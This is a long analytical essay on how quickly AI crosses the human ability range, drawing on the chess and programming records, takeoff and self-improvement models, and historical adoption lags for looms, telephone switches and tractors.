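Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each child has on average one new mutation that harms the brain, and that selection removes 1 percent of such mutations in each generation. The average person then carries 100. If people's totals differ only by chance, the standard deviation is about 10, the square root of 100. Roughly one person in fifty then carries more than 120, and about as many carry fewer than 80.

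People with fewer mutations will tend to have better-working brains, though nobody has improved the design. The calculation also leaves out how hard it would be for an engineer to improve a brain. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, as AI Impacts notes, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it.

Grace allows that we could learn something about engineering from human variation in one case, where the harm from a single mutation closely tracks the difficulty of designing a small improvement. She doesn't argue that this is impossible, and settling the question would require knowledge of the mutations themselves.

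### What the width of the range can't prove

The mutation argument also weakens a claim on Grace's side, that a wide human range suggests a slow crossing. AI Impacts had collected evidence that the range is wide, such as the tenfold differences in output between researchers in one laboratory. But if mutations guarantee wide variation anyway, we can't learn much about the pace of AI from observing it, as AI Impacts concedes at the top of the same page.

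If harmful mutations alone had at least a 50 percent chance of producing the variation we see, then seeing it can at most double the odds of a rival explanation relative to mutations, because the rival can do no better than predict the variation with certainty. Grace thinks the probability of mutations producing this variation shouldn't be very low unless someone learns more about where it comes from.

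AI Impacts mentions two findings that would be more informative than the similarity of human brains. If people were becoming more intelligent because new improvements to brain architecture were spreading, those improvements would probably be fairly easy to discover. If people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, making an AI larger might have a similar effect.

Dated crossings don't have this problem because they are based on what machines did, but each covers only a single skill. AI Impacts suggests that general intelligence may behave differently, for instance because training has less effect on it. In chess, a program that goes from beginner to champion level has to make up for all the years of practice that separate the two.

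### Alexander's four explanations

In a 2017 Slate Star Codex post, Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing and tried to reconcile them. He first considered harmful mutations. He usually likes such explanations, but he felt that this one didn't address the main puzzle, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein. He is right that the mutation argument doesn't explain this. But Grace needed only to show that variation among people is poor evidence about engineering, which doesn't require explaining the difference between mice and people.

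Alexander's next idea was that brains are built for purposes other than chess. Catching a ball requires the brain to solve difficult equations in milliseconds, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a building game. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it does only a couple of operations a second. A bad chess player may be using the brain in this roundabout way, while a master has learned to use more of its real power. If so, early programs could match bad players easily and still be decades from matching masters.

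Alexander doubted this explanation because of self-driving cars. People drive by recognising objects and moving among them, which is the kind of task brains evolved to do. Yet his impression in 2017 was that the cars had stalled for some time between the level of the worst drivers and that of the best.

Alexander also considered that machines may spend little time at a human level in any one ability. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than a person and never gets lost, but it performs badly on ice or when an animal runs into the road. Its overall performance may fall within the human range only because its strengths and weaknesses average out. He thought it strange that the average fell within that range so often.

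One of his readers, alexsloat, replied that people compare themselves with machines only where both have a chance. Nobody holds a contest between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets. This explains part of the pattern, but not the length of the chess crossing, because researchers chose chess and recorded results long before programs were any good.

Alexander's last suggestion was that the human range really is enormous. He imagined a scale of "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. He had used similar made-up numbers in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) to explain what a slow takeoff would look like. On such a scale, most of the distance from the mouse to Einstein lies between the village idiot and Einstein, so steady progress would cross the human range slowly.

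"Steady" progress could mean gaining the same number of points each year or improving by the same percentage each year, and the two give very different crossing times. Suppose AI took five years to get from the mouse to the chimpanzee. At a constant number of points, it gains two a year, and the 150 points from the village idiot to Einstein take 75 years. At a constant percentage, it doubles every five years, and the two doublings from 50 to 200 take only ten. Most of the technologies with measured rates improved by a constant percentage, so even on Alexander's numbers, a wide human range doesn't guarantee a long crossing.

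Alexander used brain size as evidence. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. He concluded that the largest and smallest human brains differ by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. By his figures, the first difference is 450 cubic centimetres and the second is between 550 and 775, so the two are less similar than he claimed. He called brain size a very weak substitute for intelligence, and said his main reason for doubting the explanation was a feeling that it couldn't possibly be true.

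Alexander also worried that if evolution made people so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once it exists, much as a bigger hydrogen bomb needs only more hydrogen. He acknowledged that this didn't match the AI of 2017, when building a better chess engine still took a lot of work. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, saw reasons to expect a limit instead. He suggested that problems may grow in complexity so quickly that extra capacity helps little, which could also explain why whales and elephants aren't cleverer than people despite their bigger brains.

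A later essay, *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, applies the idea of uneven abilities to language models. It divides thinking into producing ideas and assessing them. On this account, models went from below people to above them at producing ideas within a few years, roughly as Yudkowsky's diagram implied. The essay argues that they struggled with long chains of reasoning because they had no separate faculty for assessing ideas. It estimates that models such as o3 can manage about four dependent steps of reasoning, though its author admits to making up the number. OpenAI's 2026 win on mathematical programming problems counts against any such low limit.

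### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the diagram with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he said the distance was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year journey, and that he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the subject.

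Seven percent of 75 years is a little over five years. Yudkowsky added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. If so, AI had been in the human range for about a year when he wrote. He didn't claim that it had matched Einstein, so the crossing was unfinished, and his percentage covers only the time up to 2025, not the time the rest would take.

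The percentage also depends heavily on the task. In competitive programming, the crossing took about 9 percent of the time since the first attempt, close to Yudkowsky's figure, while in chess it took 89 percent. These percentages are also shares of time, whereas the diagram, if it was about development at all, was about effort. If developers put more work into AI in the last five years than in the previous seventy, those five years contain most of the effort despite being a small share of the time.

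The concession started an argument about what the 2008 essay had claimed. Adam Scholl took its point to be that the differences we see between people, or between people and animals, tell us little about how much intelligence is possible above the human level. Progress in language models has no bearing on that claim. The critic he was answering agreed and apologised for being sloppy. Yudkowsky then told the critic that no retraction was needed, because he had been admitting his own mistake about how long it would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

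The essay supports Scholl's reading better, since it describes a distance "in the space of brain designs" and gives no dates. But Yudkowsky did predict a fast rise in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, where he expected AI at some point to improve sharply over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". A former employee of MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, recalled understanding him to mean that AI would go within days, weeks or months from being almost useless at intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity.

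So the essay can be right that there is room above human ability even if the forecast people drew from it is wrong. Five years is short compared with the history of AI, as Yudkowsky said, but even one year is much longer than a few weeks.

### Whether imitation explains the delay

Thane Ruthenis defended the diagram in the same discussion. Language models learn by imitating text that people wrote. Text by ordinary people is easy to collect from the internet, so a model can go from random numbers to something like human ability in a single training run of a few months. Text that would teach a model to imitate a very clever person is much harder to assemble, so progress then becomes very slow. In that case, the delay near human level comes from the training method, and the distance between a dull mind and a brilliant one could still be small. Ruthenis expected a different kind of AI to cross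 that distance about as fast as the diagram suggests.

Ryan Greenblatt answered that the measurements show no such slowdown. Time horizons had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as before it, when developers were rapidly scaling up this kind of training. He added that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each doubling brings a similar gain.

Ruthenis replied that this was the wrong thing to measure. He was comparing the leap within one training run with the slower gains that follow, each of which needs new research by people, while Greenblatt was comparing one generation of models with the next. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a crossing time is measured in calendar years and spans generations of models, so Greenblatt's comparison is closer to what a forecaster needs. It is still incomplete, because a time horizon doesn't show where in the human range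 a model stands.

Results from 2026 provide a more direct test. If imitation kept models near the level of the people they learn from, they should have stalled in competitive programming, but they went on to beat the best human competitors. OpenAI's later gains there came mainly from reinforcement learning, which Ruthenis had described as less efficient and less general than imitation. He could therefore still be right about work in which nobody can check the answer quickly.

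Imitation also cannot explain the older crossings. The chess and draughts programs of the twentieth century took decades to cross the human range, though they did not learn from large amounts of human writing.

### The premise that fails

The third premise fails because the effort of getting from one level of ability to another depends on what the engineer starts with. Turning a poorly working human brain into a brilliant one might need only small changes, because evolution has already produced the rest of the brain. A programmer whose system performs at the village idiot's level may have built it in an entirely different way, one that would still need much more work to reach Einstein's level.

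The premise would be more reasonable for a machine that copied a living brain in detail, one of the routes to superintelligence that Bostrom considered. Engineers who had copied an ordinary brain would have nearly everything that went into Einstein's, though they would still have to find out which small changes made the difference.

Designing an AI system is also only part of the effort of building it. Today's language models have broadly similar architectures, yet a strong one may need far more computing power and data than a weak one.

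The last step also has a gap, because a crossing that needs little effort is fast only if someone supplies that effort at a reasonable rate. In Bostrom's formula, as Brundage describes it, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improvement. Developers could therefore cross a wide range quickly by working much harder, and even faster if AI took over part of the work. The formula may overstate how much extra effort helps, since Grace found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology strongly affects its rate of progress.

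So a fast crossing doesn't show that the diagram is right. AI may have crossed the range in competitive programming in five years because the range was narrow or because companies made an enormous effort, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. The similarity of human brains isn't a good reason for a forecaster to replace a baseline of years or decades with one of days. A good reason would have to come from how AI itself is improving.

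## Whether earlier crossings are a sound baseline for AI

A forecaster who uses past crossings as a baseline assumes the next one will be like them, so if most took decades, the next one probably will too. For AI, this reasoning works only if the recorded crossings are a fair sample, developers put in about as much effort as before, people still make the improvements, and the new tasks are as narrow as the old ones.

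None of these assumptions holds completely, but the baseline can still be useful if we know in which direction each failure biases the estimate and roughly by how much.

### Which crossings get recorded

Dating a crossing requires measurements of people and machines on the same task, so most of the well-dated AI cases are contests. If a machine now comforts frightened patients as well as a new nurse does, probably nobody recorded when it reached that level. Machines may also cross the human range faster in contests than in work that is harder to check.

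The record also over-represents tasks at which machines already outperform people. People wrote histories of Go programs because AlphaGo beat the champions, and fewer people will write the history of a robot that still folds laundry worse than hotel staff do. Leaving out such unfinished crossings makes the typical crossing look shorter than it is.

Other biases make earlier crossings look longer. The top of the human range is unusually high in games like chess because so many people compete. When a machine goes from beginner to champion in a year or two, there may be so few results in between that researchers overlook the case.

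Counting only finished crossings makes recent ones look faster than they are. A crossing that began in 2021 can appear on a 2026 list of finished cases only if it took five years or less. Suppose language models reached beginner level at five tasks in 2021 and have since passed the best human at one of them. The list would include only that one crossing, though the other four are taking longer. The median for all five tasks would be more than five years, but nobody can yet say how much more.

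### Correcting for unfinished cases

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they study survival, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. They often use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each unfinished case for as long as it has lasted and then drops it. Each time a crossing finishes, the method updates the share of cases that last longer:

new share = old share × (1 − crossings finished / cases still under way)

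For example, six completed crossings took about 3, 18, 21, 30, 30 and 49 years, based on AI cases from ImageNet to chess. Their median is 25.5 years. Suppose there are also two hypothetical tasks on which machines have spent 20 and 40 years in the human range without passing the best person.

| Length in years | Cases still under way | Crossings finished | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
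| 3 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 18 | 7 | 1 | 75% |
| 21 | 5 | 1 | 60% |
| 30 | 4 | 2 | 30% |
| 49 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The share falls below half at 30 years, so the corrected median is 30. It would still be 30 if we counted the 21-year StarCraft crossing as unfinished, which it may be. Adding competitive programming, which took five years, would lower the median of the completed crossings from 25.5 to 21 but leave the corrected median at 30. The corrected median is this stable partly by luck, because two of the six crossings took 30 years.

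The method assumes that unfinished cases are like the others, except that we stopped observing them early. If they are unfinished because the tasks are harder, the true median is higher still. The calculation also leaves out every task on which machines have not reached beginner level, which can take a long time, as it did in programming.

### Effort then and now

Researchers neglected draughts for decades, and the prize money in Go was small by today's standards. By 2023, annual investment in AI software and hardware was in the tens of billions, according to Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk.

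The growth of that effort matters as much as its size. According to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year since about 2022.

We can use these figures to roughly adjust the old crossing times. Davidson mentions a forecast that extrapolated past trends to a doubling of computing power per dollar every 2.5 years. At that rate, computing power would have grown about 800,000-fold over the 49 years of the chess crossing. The computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year, so it grows that much in eight to ten years. By the same calculation, a 30-year crossing, such as the one in Go, would take five or six years.

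On this measure, the five-year crossing in competitive programming was about as fast as we would expect from a crossing like the one in Go at today's pace of investment. But the adjustment is crude because it applies a recent hardware trend to the 1950s, treats computing power as the only thing that improved the programs, and compares the computing power used to run old programs with the computing power used to train new ones.

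More effort also doesn't guarantee faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. Some of the extra effort in AI may likewise be needed just to keep progress at its earlier rate.

Effort can't grow this fast forever either. Developers have increased their largest training runs partly by using a bigger share of the world's chips for each one. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, but that by 2030 there would be room for only a 10- to 100-fold increase. After that, he expected growth in the largest training runs, counting better software, to fall from about fivefold a year to about 2.5-fold. Local opposition could slow growth sooner. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months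 of 2026, according to a press report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### How much of the research AI does

People designed the chess programs, and a better chess program did not help them design the next one. Some game programs, such as Cepheus in poker, improved through practice, but people had chosen the method. Language models can write code and run experiments, so a better model can help build its successor.

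According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote its code themselves until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 had coding agents write and edit whole files. The article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company released a preview of its coding agent.

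Spending on AI has also risen quickly at OpenAI, where the median researcher's AI use cost almost nothing per day in February 2026 and about $600 per day in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Cunningham and colleagues also report that, in decisions about AI research, an Anthropic model made a better choice than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025.

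But code and spending are poor measures of progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person each day in 2026 as in 2024, but they probably did not make eight times as many discoveries. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain for themselves, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high.

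METR also tested whether agents could improve a program for training a small language model. Contributors to a public project had already made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further one percent improvement took a person about 16 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue the work, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder.

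Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps people pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. If AI contributes this way, each new model may bring a burst of easy improvements and then leave the difficult ones to people.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI's help with research shortens future crossings, but by how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. In their model, this happens when

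(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The economists assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so they set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last term at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle term must therefore be more than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15.

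For each gain to lead to the next, a model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. That extra research would improve efficiency by about 15 percent, which would add roughly one more point.

To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave researchers no clear help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end. The gain per point is then

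4^(1/16) − 1 = 9 percent

This is below the threshold of 15 percent per point, which would have required productivity to rise about ninefold over those 16 points. The same calculation gives only 2 to 4 percent per point for the gains in METR's survey.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still matter for a baseline. At 9 percent per point, each point gained leads to about 0.56 of another, which leads to about 0.31 more, and the total approaches 2.3 points. Progress would eventually be more than twice as fast as without the feedback. With the survey figures, it would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

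The conclusion that feedback is below the threshold depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below their 9 percent estimate of feedback. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort is probably growing faster than the paper assumes and the return to that effort is lower, which would raise the threshold.

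In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also predicts that AI's contribution per point will keep rising, so a figure for the past two years may not apply to the next two.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI has taken over all AI research, better software alone could make progress faster and faster, even with a fixed supply of chips. Part of their evidence is that image recognition programs needed only one-eighteenth as much computing power in 2017 as in 2012 for the same results. They judge that software has generally improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. The obstacles they identify are that a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each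 new model can take months.

People still do much of the research, so the forecast can be right even if the feedback is too weak today. But it depends on AI doing every part of the work well. If one part of a program already runs at half its maximum speed, AI can at most double that part's speed, and further progress then depends on the other parts.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model includes both growing effort and AI's own contribution. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent. Like the crossing formula, it divides a distance by a speed.

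The distance is the extra computing power, adjusted for better software, that developers would need to train the more capable AI. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. In a simple version without automation, the largest training run grows by about half a factor of ten each year, so the time is

4 / 0.5 = 8 years

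A more detailed version gives 12 years without automation and 5 years with it. When Davidson varied all the uncertain inputs, the median was about 3 years, with an 80 percent range from under 1 year to more than 12.

The evidence he lists for the distance is how much more GPT-3 could do than GPT-2, how much computing power different kinds of training might need, and how ability varies with brain size in people and animals. He doesn't include the decades that machines took to cross the human range in games. He calls one of the brain estimates a heroic extrapolation, because it assumes that if a 10 percent larger brain adds about five IQ points, a brain ten times as large would add 120. Grace's objection that differences between people are a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine also applies to this estimate.

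Past crossing times could provide only a loose check on the model. A crossing goes from the level of a beginner to that of the best human at one task, whereas Davidson's estimate covers AI reaching a professional's level at one task after another. If every task took five years to cross, but AI reached beginner level at the last task ten years after it did at the first, the whole process would take fifteen years.

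The speedup from AI's help is the more useful result for a baseline. In Davidson's simulations, automation makes the process about 2.5 times as fast, close to the 2.3 implied by the 9 percent estimate. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two calculations cover different periods and both depend on guesses.

Scott Alexander changed the inputs to Davidson's model on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. Most changes moved the date of human-level AI but still left a sudden acceleration. The acceleration disappeared when he assumed that extra researchers add almost nothing because the work must happen in order, or that progress has to wait for jobs AI can't do. In 2023, he also thought that Davidson's date for a surge in investment, around 2034, already looked far too late.

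### Many skills in one system

Different programs crossed the human range in chess and draughts, so one crossing had little to do with the other. But a better training method can improve a single language model's programming, mathematics and medical answers. For example, AI's results in student programming and mathematics contests rose together between 2025 and 2026.

These cases are therefore not independent, and ten crossings by language models are weaker evidence than ten by unrelated machines would be. Many crossings may happen within a few years of each other if the shared method keeps working, but progress on all the tasks may stall together if it reaches a limit.

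The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no single right answer to when AI as a whole will cross the human range. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One formula may give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally reasonable formula may give it a very different number.

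Suppose an AI can do 90 percent of office tasks but only 10 percent of manual ones. It can do half of all tasks if both kinds count equally, but only 18 percent if manual work counts for nine-tenths of the total. Changing the weights alone could therefore move the same AI from near the bottom of the scale to the middle.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. They warn against drawing broad conclusions from either. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't mean they can do everything a person with that score can. An absurd mistake in recognising a photograph doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it.

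A weighting can still be reasonable for a particular purpose. The longer version of Davidson's work, *Takeoff speeds report*, weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. Those weights suit a question about the economy but would be a strange way to measure danger or wisdom. The report also acknowledges that nobody can yet measure the resulting percentage directly.

The objection counts against estimating a single crossing time for AI in general, but not against estimating crossing times for individual tasks, where people and machines can be ranked by rating or speed. Forecasts from this baseline should therefore cover one named task at a time.

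Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to do this. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms and at other work whose results can be checked quickly, while its progress elsewhere stays slow. If AI crossed the human range in programming in five years, that would then be a poor guide to how long it would take in nursing or management.

### Three reference classes

The choice of reference class changes the estimate more than any correction within a class. The table compares three candidates.

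| Reference class | Typical crossing time | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All machines | About 20 years, from 3 to about 80 | Has the most cases and includes physical work | Mixes machines working alone with people using machines |
| AI in single tasks | About 30 years with unfinished cases, from 3 to 49 | Compares a machine directly with people at one task | Mostly games, often with little money or computing power |
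| Language models | About 5 years | Uses current methods and current levels of effort | Has one finished crossing, and slow ones can't have finished yet |

The estimate for all machines is the median of twelve dated figures from spinning, arithmetic, steam carriages and AI. Some are only minimum times, and two describe the same spinning machines on different measures. Leaving out the figure of about 80 years for people with calculators lowers the median only to 19 years. The figures usefully show how much crossing times vary, but spinning machines and language models have so little in common that the median deserves little trust.

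AI in single tasks is the best-documented class. Its main weakness as a baseline is that most of its crossings took place before developers had today's methods and money. The rough adjustment for computing power would cut its 30 years to five or six, close to the figure for language models. Their agreement would not be independent confirmation, because the adjustment already assumes today's pace of investment.

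Language models are the most similar to the systems whose progress we want to forecast, so they would be the obvious baseline if they had twenty finished crossings. But they have only one with dates from near the bottom of the human range to the top, and it is in competitive programming, where answers are easy to check.

### How to weight the classes

It is reasonable to give language models more weight the more closely the new task resembles the one on which they have already crossed the human range. We can judge the resemblance by three conditions: a language model does the task, someone can check its answers quickly, and developers are spending heavily on it. If all three hold, language models get 60 percent of the weight, AI in single tasks 30 percent and all machines 10 percent. Each condition that fails moves 20 points from language models to AI in single tasks.

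The weights should apply to probabilities, because averaging 5 years and 30 years gives a number that neither class supports. Suppose we want the chance that AI will pass the best human within ten years of reaching beginner level. Four of the twelve figures for all machines are under ten years, which gives one in three. The Kaplan–Meier table gives one in eight for AI in single tasks. The record for language models is too short for a figure, so we assume 70 percent.

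| Conditions met | Weights: language models / AI in single tasks / all machines | Chance of crossing within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 49% |
| 2 | 40 / 50 / 10 | 38% |
| 1 | 20 / 70 / 10 | 26% |
| 0 | 0 / 90 / 10 | 15% |

A new mathematics contest would meet all three conditions. Negotiating contracts might meet only two, because it can take years to find out whether a contract was good. Both the weights and the 70 percent are judgments, and a forecaster should try other values. With 50 percent instead of 70, the figure in the top row falls from 49 to 37 percent.

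### Signs that a baseline has stopped holding

A forecaster can test the baseline by choosing tasks now, before anyone knows which ones AI will cross quickly. If each of four tasks has a one-in-eight chance of a crossing within ten years, the chance of at least three such crossings is less than 1 percent. Three fast crossings would therefore be strong evidence that the old AI cases no longer apply. The evidence would be weaker if all three came from the same language model, and weaker still if the forecaster had picked the tasks after seeing the results.

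The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether AI has begun to drive its own improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly improvements in AI feed back into further improvement with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty, small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next. That growth can begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be fast without it, for example because companies are buying more chips.

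The paper therefore recommends measuring the research process itself, including how long each development cycle takes and how much of an improvement carries over to the next model. The gain in research productivity per point of capability would also be useful to track. If careful experiments, not just surveys, showed a gain above 15 percent for several models in a row, past crossing times would probably overestimate future ones.

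A slowdown in investment would be the clearest test. If computing power and staff stopped growing but AI kept improving at the same rate or faster, AI would probably be doing much of the work itself, and even the five-year figure might be too long. If progress slowed along with investment, the five-year figure would reflect a period of unusual spending, and the older AI cases should get more weight.

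## How long replacement took after machines outperformed people

When people will stop doing a task depends both on when AI passes the best human at it and on the adoption lag, the time from when a machine outperforms people to when it does most of the work. Anyone who sees people still doing a job may conclude that no machine can do it yet, even if one already outperforms them. Weaving, telephone switching and farming have records good enough to show, at least roughly, when machines outperformed people and when they took over most of the work.

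### Handloom weavers

Edmund Cartwright built his first power loom in the mid-1780s, but the number of handloom weavers in Britain kept growing for about three decades. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, puts the peak at nearly 250,000, around 1810–20.

For most of this apparent adoption lag, the power loom was worse than a hand weaver. Cartwright's first loom needed two men, and he spent about £30,000 without producing a profitable one. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, a good hand weaver averaged 65 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, while Horrocks's loom averaged 35. Power looms matched hand weavers by about 1820, then reached 100 picks a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860. The number of hand weavers therefore grew while the loom was still within the range of human performance. They were in demand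 because spinning machines had made yarn cheap, and in the best years they earned two or three times as much as a labourer.

Those wages explain why mill owners bought a loom that was slower than a person. They could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and they hired women to tend it for less than a hand weaver earned. A machine that stiffened the yarn with flour paste let one weaver and an assistant tend two looms, which together made 70 picks a minute. Allen calculates that, at the wages of 1800–14, a mill with this equipment earned a 15 percent return once its looms reached 38 picks. If hand weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, the looms would have needed about 64 picks just to be worth installing.

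Power looms had driven Britain's cotton hand weavers out of business by the 1840s, about two decades after matching their performance. The same looms could weave linen with minor changes, but weavers in Ulster still made linen by hand because labour there was cheap, at about a shilling a day for a man. Power weaving spread in Ulster only in the 1850s, after the Famine had reduced the population and wages had risen. Low wages probably delayed replacement in Lancashire too, where hand weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s.

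Growing demand can also hide replacement for a while. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, repeats a claim, made at the time, that power weaving had expanded the cotton trade so much that it put comparatively few hand looms out of use.

### Telephone operators

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved money nor improved service. By about 1917 the switches could match human operators on speed and accuracy, and AT&T began recommending them for large cities.

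*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that automatic switching covered 32 percent of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. It probably passed half in about 1936, which makes the adoption lag about 19 years. The last local exchange with human operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in 1978.

As in weaving, the number of workers rose at first. Going by census figures in the same paper, the telephone industry had about 140,000 operators in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930. AT&T automated almost a third of its system during those years, but growth in telephone traffic added more operator jobs than the switches removed.

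Automatic switches could connect calls as well as operators could, but operators also wrote the tickets for billing, looked up numbers and helped callers who were in trouble. Callers asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and they couldn't dial the name until AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial. The company also had to replace handsets, print new directories, sometimes put up new buildings, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices. According to an economic history article from the Richmond Fed, managers also valued the operators' flexibility and disliked handing part of the work to the customer.

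After AT&T had solved these problems, the size of each market determined when it switched. An exchange with Q subscribers has

possible connections = Q × (Q − 1) / 2

so 2,000 subscribers have about 2 million possible connections and 45,000 have more than a billion. In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, the savings from automation grow with the number of connections. A city with 22 times as many subscribers would therefore save about 500 times as much. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their sample had automated at least partly, compared with 7 percent of those ranked below 500th.

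The national transition was slow, but it could be sudden for individual telephone operators. Most of the smaller cities switched to dial service in a single day, and the number of operators there fell by nearly half. The rest stayed on to handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, because offices and services were hiring. Women who were already operators were more likely to be in worse-paid work or not working ten years later.

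### Farm horses

Tractors competed with animals, not people, but their spread is unusually well documented. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, a year after Ford launched the Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor. By 1960 it had fallen to about 3 million. The table uses figures from Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*.

| Year | Tractors' share of farm pulling power | Share of farms with a tractor |
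|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 11% | 4% |
| 1930 | 40% | 14% |
| 1940 | 65% | 23% |
| 1950 | 88% | 47% |
| 1959–60 | 97% | 72% |

Tractors supplied half the pulling power by about 1934, but it took until about 1951 for half of all farms to have one. The gap arose because larger farms bought tractors first and one tractor could pull as much as several horses. The first column measures capacity, so it may overstate tractors' share of the work, because in 1940 four-fifths of farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules.

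Tractors were slow to replace horses partly because early models couldn't do every job on a farm. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) quotes a study from the time, which found that early tractors could do 77 percent of the field operations in growing grain but only 38 percent in row crops such as corn, because they were too low to drive between growing plants. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining operations, and five or six horses could work the whole farm without one. In 1925, International Harvester began selling the Farmall, a taller tractor designed for all these jobs. Tractors spread mainly in the wheat states during the 1920s and in the corn states during the 1930s.

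Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that better tractors and changing wages can explain the whole delay. Real farm wages fell by half between 1930 and 1934, which made horses, the more labour-intensive option, cheaper to keep using. Real wages then doubled in the 1940s, when tractors spread quickly. A model in which farmers choose the cheapest method each year reproduces the actual pace of adoption well. Olmstead and Rhode add that the prices of horses and feed responded to the spread of tractors, which they think helps explain why earlier studies found so little difference in cost between horses and tractors.

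These explanations suggest that farmers' stubbornness did little to delay the adoption of tractors. They also make it unclear when to start measuring the delay. Tractors took about 17 years to supply half the pulling power counting from the Fordson, but only about nine counting from the Farmall, the first tractor that could do most of a horse's work on a corn farm.

### Whether adoption has become faster

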